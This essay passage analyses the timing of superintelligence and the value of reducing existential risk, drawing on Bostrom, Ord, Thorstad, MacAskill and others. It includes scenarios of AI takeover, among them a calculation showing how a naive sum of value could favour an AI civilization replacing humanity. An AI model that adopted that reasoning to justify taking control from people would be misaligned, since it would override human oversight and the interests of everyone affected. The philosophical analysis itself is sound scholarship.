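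A government that expects AGI in 2090 can reasonably leave most of the work of preparing for it to its successors, who will know more about the technology. If AGI is likely by 2038, today's voters would bear the burden of preparing and most of the harm if their government failed to prepare.

### People who will die anyway

In his reply to Alexander, MacAskill also warned that an argument based on people now alive might turn some people into "AI-accelerationists". They might decide that aligned AI could make them immortal, that the danger was small by comparison, and that developers should go faster.

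In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026), whose 2002 paper defined existential risk, considers only the interests of people who already exist. About 170,000 of them die every day, and without a great advance in medicine, the rest will die too. He therefore compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette.

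His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. If it is never launched, people have 40 years left on average. Superintelligence could lead to medicine that keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, and at a 20-year-old's death rate people would live about 1,400 more years. If the chance that the launch kills everyone is *x*, launching gives people more years on average whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any risk below 97 percent.

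The result depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 percent. If nothing that happens more than a century from now counts, the limit is about 60 percent. If people care less about later years, discounting them at 3 percent a year, Bostrom's formula gives a limit of about 44 percent.

Waiting is usually better than either of these choices, because research can make AI safer in the meantime. Bostrom calculated, without discounting, how long people now alive should want to wait at different levels of risk and speeds of research.

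| Yearly reduction in the remaining risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

In the middle row, the risk is 20 percent, and a year of research removes a tenth of it, or 2 percentage points. During that year, one person in forty dies who might have lived for centuries. A launch would have had only an 80 percent chance of saving them, so the loss is also about 2 points, and there is little reason to wait. With a risk of 50 percent, a year of research removes 5 points and the loss from deaths is only 1.25 points, so waiting is clearly better.

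Ord also put the risk of an existential catastrophe at 20 percent if AGI arrives. Someone who shared his estimate, expected safety research to remove a tenth of the risk each year, and cared only about people now alive would want a delay of months. The danger to those people is a good reason to fund safety research, since faster research leaves them better off in any of these cases, but it is a much weaker reason for a long moratorium.

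Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can study the real system, so he thinks a pause of months or a few years at that point could be very valuable. He summarizes his view as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also lists many ways a badly run pause could backfire, for example if governments exempted their armed forces and AI development moved into secret military projects.

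Readers on LessWrong criticized the premise. One wrote that if earlier generations had reasoned like this, they would have gambled everything on slim chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom said he would not endorse this moral stance, all things considered, but he thought it might be part of a more plausible view and that its implications were worth knowing.

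The mathematician Olle Häggström, who counts Bostrom among the main influences on his thinking about AI, argues in *Full speed ahead!* that the model leaves out most of what people want. Almost nobody, he says, would accept a 95 percent risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030, or even a 1 percent risk, for a chance to live to 1,000. Many people now alive also care about what happens after their deaths, and that concern is as much theirs as their wish for a longer life. He thinks developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they take such a gamble, and he complains that Bostrom never mentions consent.

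Part of this objection holds even for someone who cares only about how long they live. Bostrom notes that the best launch date varies from person to person. In a rich country, an 80-year-old has about a 1 in 20 chance of dying within the year, so with a 20 percent risk and the middle row's rate of research, she would do better to launch at once. A healthy 20-year-old has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance. She loses almost nothing by waiting a year for AI to become safer, and the same will be true for many years. An early launch would risk the 20-year-old's life mostly for the benefit of much older people.

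She might also get the cure without superintelligence. Bostrom accepts that if doctors found another way to slow ageing, people could reasonably wait much longer for AI. In his example, people expect the rate of age-related decline to fall by 90 percent within five years. They could then spend 50 years making AI safe and lose fewer lives to the delay than they would in a ten-year wait without the breakthrough. He doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is. For people who care only about those now alive, research on ageing could therefore make a long delay much easier to accept.

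## How much weight a long future adds

Ord, Karnofsky and MacAskill all treat an AI catastrophe as vastly worse once future generations count, because there could be so many of them. But people will live in the year 10,000 only if humanity also survives the next eighty centuries, and preventing a disaster this century does nothing to stop later ones. Six years before *The Precipice*, Ord (2014) presented a simple model that accounts for this in *Modelling the value of existential risk reduction*, and found the value of reducing existential risk to be "large, but not overwhelming".

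### The same risk in every century

Suppose a century of civilization is worth *v*, and in every century humanity has the same chance, *r*, of dying out. Count a century only if humanity survives to the end of it. The chance of that is 1 − *r* for this century, (1 − *r*)² for the next and so on, so the average value of the future is

*V* = *v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + …

Multiplying every term by 1 − *r* gives the same series without its first term. So *V* − (1 − *r*)*V* = *v*(1 − *r*), which simplifies to *V* = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. If *r* is always 1 in 6, Ord's figure for the next hundred years, the whole future is worth only 5*v*.

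Suppose somebody removes all of this century's risk but can't change any later century's. Humanity is then certain to get this century, worth *v*, and will end it with the same prospects it has today, worth *V*. The value of the future therefore rises by *v*, from *V* to *v* + *V*, whatever *r* is. It rises from 5*v* to 6*v* if the risk is 1 in 6, and from 999*v* to 1,000*v* if the risk is 1 in 1,000.

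Sittler (2018), in *The expected value of the long-term future*, explains the model at length and quotes Ord's notes on it. If the risk is high, there isn't much future to save, and if it is low, there isn't much risk to remove. Ord adds that "there is no sweet spot between these extremes". Halving this century's risk would add half a century on average. He thought this gain roughly in keeping with the difficulty of achieving it, since people might have to give up new technologies or live under much more surveillance.

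Even so, counting all the later centuries makes the work six times as valuable, because removing a 1 in 6 chance of losing this century is worth only *v*/6 for this century alone. On the most pessimistic reading of Lifland's comparison of charities, AI safety work costs $37,500 per life saved among people now alive. Dividing by six gives $6,250, still more than the $4,500 for bed nets.

That comparison assumes that bed nets do nothing for later centuries. Alexandrie and Eden, in *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost-effective?*, accept that all future lives count equally but question the longtermist assumption that population would recover after a loss. Parfit thought the death of everyone far worse than the death of 99 percent because the survivors could rebuild. If the population instead stayed 99 percent smaller than it would have been in every later century, most of the future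 would be lost in either case. Saving a child from malaria would likewise add descendants to every later century, so the long future would multiply the value of bed nets as well as AI safety. This seems less likely if food, energy or computers limit the population, because the survivors' descendants would then eventually grow back to that limit.

Later centuries might also be worth more than this one. If their value grows steadily, so that the tenth century is worth 10*v*, removing this century's 1 in 6 risk gains 6*v*. If it grows with the square of time, so that the tenth is worth 100*v*, the gain is 66*v*. Karnofsky's digital people could raise the value of later centuries much more. If every century after this one were worth 1,000*v*, the gain would be about 830*v*, even if the risk in each of them stayed at 1 in 6.

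### Why the danger has to be concentrated in our time

The other way to get a large number is to assume that the risk falls. Suppose it is 1 in 6 this century and 1 in 10,000 in every century afterwards. If humanity survives this century, its future is worth 10,000*v*, counting this century. Removing a 1 in 6 chance of losing that future is worth about 1,667*v*. AI safety work that cost $37,500 a life would now do as much good as saving a life for $3.75.

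A risk of 1 in 10,000 per century is about what nature alone might pose. Ord observes that humans have survived natural dangers for some 2,000 centuries, so those dangers can't be very large. If they had a 1 percent chance of killing everyone each century, humanity would have had about a 1 in 500 million chance of lasting this long. At 1 in 10,000, it would have had an 82 percent chance. The calculation therefore assumes that people will soon eliminate nearly all the dangers they have created.

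The table shows the gain from removing a 1 in 6 risk this century, if the same risk returns for a while and then drops for good. The gain depends heavily on how soon that drop comes.

| Centuries of high risk, including this one | Later risk 1 in 100 | Later risk 1 in 10,000 | Later risk 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17*v* | 1,667*v* | 166,667*v* |
| 5 | 8.6*v* | 804*v* | 80,376*v* |
| 10 | 4.0*v* | 324*v* | 32,302*v* |
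| 20 | 1.5*v* | 53*v* | 5,218*v* |
| 50 | 1.0*v* | 1.2*v* | 23*v* |

If high risk lasts for fifty centuries, humanity will almost certainly die out before that period ends, whatever anyone does about AI now. Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* extends the model to more complicated patterns of risk and to projects whose effects fade at different speeds.

Ord included a shortened version of the model as an appendix to The Precipice. The book's title names the condition that the model requires. Ord uses "the Precipice" for the present age, when people have the power to destroy themselves but have not yet made themselves safe. He compares it to Russian roulette, which nobody can keep playing for long, and expects it to last a few centuries at most, because humanity will either bring the risk down or die. This argument shows that people can't survive a high level of risk forever,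 but not whether they will reduce it in time.

Karnofsky's version is the transition to a world that humans no longer run. He thinks a digital civilization could follow, and that it might stay stable for billions of years, spread over so many stars that no single disaster would end it. His series therefore describes a future in which risk falls sharply and each century is worth much more.

MacAskill's concern is that bad values will become entrenched, so the model needs a small change. Suppose a campaign gives the world better values that add *w* to every century, but each century they have a chance *s* of being lost. By the same reasoning as before, the campaign is worth *w*(1 − *s*)/*s*. If *s* is 1 in 6, that is 5*w*. If AI fixes the new values in place and *s* falls to 1 in 10,000, it is 9,999*w*. MacAskill's argument therefore depends on changes in values becoming rare soon, just as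 Ord's depends on the risk of extinction becoming low soon.

### Thorstad's doubts

The philosopher David Thorstad has made the most detailed case against expecting such a fall. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), he uses Ord's model to argue that people who think the risk is very high should usually think it *less* valuable to reduce it. Suppose a project removes one percentage point of this century's risk. The project adds 0.05*v* if every century has a 20 percent risk, but ten times as much if every century has a 2 percent risk, because the future it protects is longer.

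A later version, *High risk, low reward*, illustrates this with a person who has a 20 percent chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only the weekend, she should do almost anything to survive it, but if it lasts all year, she will almost certainly die anyway and would do better to enjoy the days she has.

Thorstad thinks that the usual reason for believing the risk is high is also a reason to doubt that it will fall. Ord fears powerful new technologies, and there will be more of them. Bostrom compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a discovery that destroys the civilization that makes it. If there is always more to invent, the danger never ends. Sittler considers the case in which people eventually invent everything worth inventing. If 500 of those inventions each carry a 1 percent risk of destroying humanity, it has less than a 1 percent chance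 of surviving them all.

Ord hopes that humanity will grow wiser as it matures. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad asks how much difference this could make, using unity as an example. A country with 5 percent of the world's people that began to care about everyone would see 20 times as much at stake in extinction. But in the example above, the risk has to fall more than 1,600-fold. This is a fair challenge to Ord, though risk needn't fall in proportion to how much people care. For example, if a city came to care enough about fire to ban thatched roofs, the ban might cut the danger far more than twentyfold.

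Thorstad considers Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic argument one of the best for expecting risk to fall. As people get richer, extra consumption benefits them less and they have more to lose by dying, so they should spend a growing share of their income on safety. Thorstad replies that risk in the model comes from consumption, whereas the worst dangers come from technology. Safety technology can itself be dangerous, since a machine that could push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one toward it. Countries may also spend too little on safety because each would prefer that others pay.

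*Summary*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum about another of Thorstad's papers, describes a mistake that he thinks makes the usual estimates far too high. Writers multiply a tiny reduction in humanity's total risk by the value of an enormous future, without asking how low the risk must stay for humanity to last that long. To have even a one in 100 million chance of surviving a billion years, or ten million centuries, humanity would need an average risk below about 2 in a million per century. A project that makes this century safer does not lower the risk in later centuries.

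### What the replies can establish

Thorstad's critics have a good answer to anyone who is sure that the risk will stay high. At 1 in 6 a century, the chance of surviving a million years is about 1 in 10⁷⁹², and nobody knows enough about the future to be that pessimistic. *The discount rate is not zero*, another post on the forum, argues that some risk will always remain, so the expected future is much smaller than the vast one people describe. But how much smaller depends heavily on how much risk remains, which nobody knows either.

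Suppose there is a 99 percent chance that the risk stays at 1 in 6 forever, and a 1 percent chance that it drops to 1 in a million after this century. Removing this century's risk then gains about 1,668*v* on average, about as much as if the risk were certain to drop to 1 in 10,000. A commenter on *The discount rate is not zero* argued similarly that the long future matters unless one is more than 99 percent sure that no safe, stable state is possible. The commenter cited the climate economist Martin Weitzman, who found that the lowest plausible discount rate dominates the average over long periods.

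This reply restores the large numbers but makes them very hard to trust. If there is a 1 percent chance that the risk is 1 in a billion, the gain is over a million *v*. The gain keeps growing as one imagines safer futures, up to some physical limit. Ord notes that the Earth should stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years, and other stars will last much longer. A donor who relies on such a calculation is relying on a guess about how safe the safest possible civilization would be, and that guess affects the result far more than anything known about AI.

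Space settlement would make a lasting fall in risk easier to believe. Rendall (2024), in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, agrees with Thorstad that dealing with one danger at a time won't be enough in the long run and that humanity needs a "real game-changer". If ten settlements each had an independent 1 in 6 chance of dying out in a given century, the chance of losing all ten in that century would be about 1 in 60 million. A plague on one settlement might never reach the others, but hostile AI could spread anywhere a spacecraft or a radio signal can travel, so settling space is a poor defence against the danger that worries these three authors most.

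### Could safe AI end the danger?

AI might itself lower the later risk. A well-designed superintelligence could spot engineered diseases early, help governments keep agreements and stop anyone from building a dangerous rival. Thorstad mentions this possibility in a footnote to *High risk, low reward* but sets it aside because it raises questions about AI that he couldn't settle in one paper. His criticisms of wisdom and economic growth as reasons to expect risk to fall therefore don't address AI, the reason that matters most here.

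If safe AI were certain to lower the risk to 1 in 10,000, removing Ord's 1 in 10 risk from unaligned AI would gain about 1,000*v*. If it has only a 10 percent chance of doing so, and the risk otherwise stays at 1 in 6, the gain is about 100*v*, or a hundred centuries of human life. That is still enormous, though far less than the largest estimates.

Safe AI could also make things worse. If it packed five hundred years of invention into twenty, the period of danger would be shorter but contain no fewer dangers, and people might invent every technology that could destroy civilization before they had learned to deal with the first.

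The remedy also has a drawback, because an AI that can stop anyone, anywhere, from building a weapon can stop them from doing other things too. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, agrees with MacAskill that AGI could keep a civilization's values from changing. The same abilities that could end the danger of extinction could also make a tyranny permanent, so anyone who counts the first as a benefit of safe AI has to count the second against it.

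### If AI outlives humanity

In Ord's simple model, nothing of value happens after a catastrophe. This is reasonable for an asteroid, but an AI that took over might build its own civilization, as MacAskill emphasizes. Suppose that civilization would last as long as ours, and each of its centuries would be worth some fraction *q* of a human one. Preventing the takeover then gains 1,000*v* × (1 − *q*) instead of 1,000*v*. If the AI systems feel nothing and care about nothing worthwhile, *q* is zero and the gain is still 1,000*v*. If *q* is 0.9, the gain falls to 100*v*. If their civilization is full of suffering, *q* is negative and the takeover is worse than extinction.

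Simply adding up value across the centuries can favor an AI takeover if AI systems are better at surviving than people are. Suppose humans would always face a 1 in 6 risk each century, so that a humanity that got through this one would have a future worth 6*v*. If an AI civilization faced a risk of 1 in a million, its future would be worth about 10,000*v*, even if each of its centuries were worth only a hundredth of a human one. Few people would welcome the takeover on those grounds, which suggests that most people object to being replaced for reasons that the sum leaves out.

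### If the future might be bad

Later generations are a reason to secure humanity's survival only if their lives will be good on balance. Sittler calculates the value of the future by multiplying the chance of reaching each period by the number of beings alive in it and the average value of their lives, which can be negative, and then adding up the results for all periods.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a surviving civilization has a 30 percent chance of turning out as bad as a good one would be good. The average value of the future is then 70 − 30 = 40 percent of the value of a good one, and the gain falls from 1,667*v* to about 667*v*. If the chance is 50 percent, the gain is zero. If a bad future would be three times as bad as a good one is good, a 25 percent chance is enough to reduce the gain to zero.

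Competition could produce a bad future even without a tyrant, one that almost nobody would have chosen. Assadi calls this an evolutionary future. For example, early farmers were hungrier and sicker than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people from the same land, so farmers won the fights over territory and their way of life spread. Competition for work might likewise make digital minds more devoted to their jobs or more afraid of doing them badly. In an extreme case that Assadi takes from Bostrom, they lose consciousness because it doesn't help them compete.

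Assadi thinks a world government, strong cooperation between countries and weapons that favour defence could each prevent this. If each had a 50% chance of not appearing, even when the others hadn't appeared, the chance of getting none would be one in eight. He doesn't say how good or bad an evolutionary future would be, and warns that trying to prevent one might be hopeless or create new dangers.

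One reason for optimism is that beings who found life unbearable could end it, so a civilization of miserable people might not last. But copies of a person on someone else's server might not have that choice. Anyone who takes this possibility seriously has less reason to ensure humanity's survival and more reason to work on who controls digital minds and what their owners may do to them.

The change is greatest for someone with a person-affecting view who wants to prevent miserable lives but sees no gain in creating happy ones. On that view, the lives a long future adds can make the outcome worse but not better. This person would still want to stop an AI from killing everyone now alive, but would have to weigh those deaths against the misery that survival might make possible.
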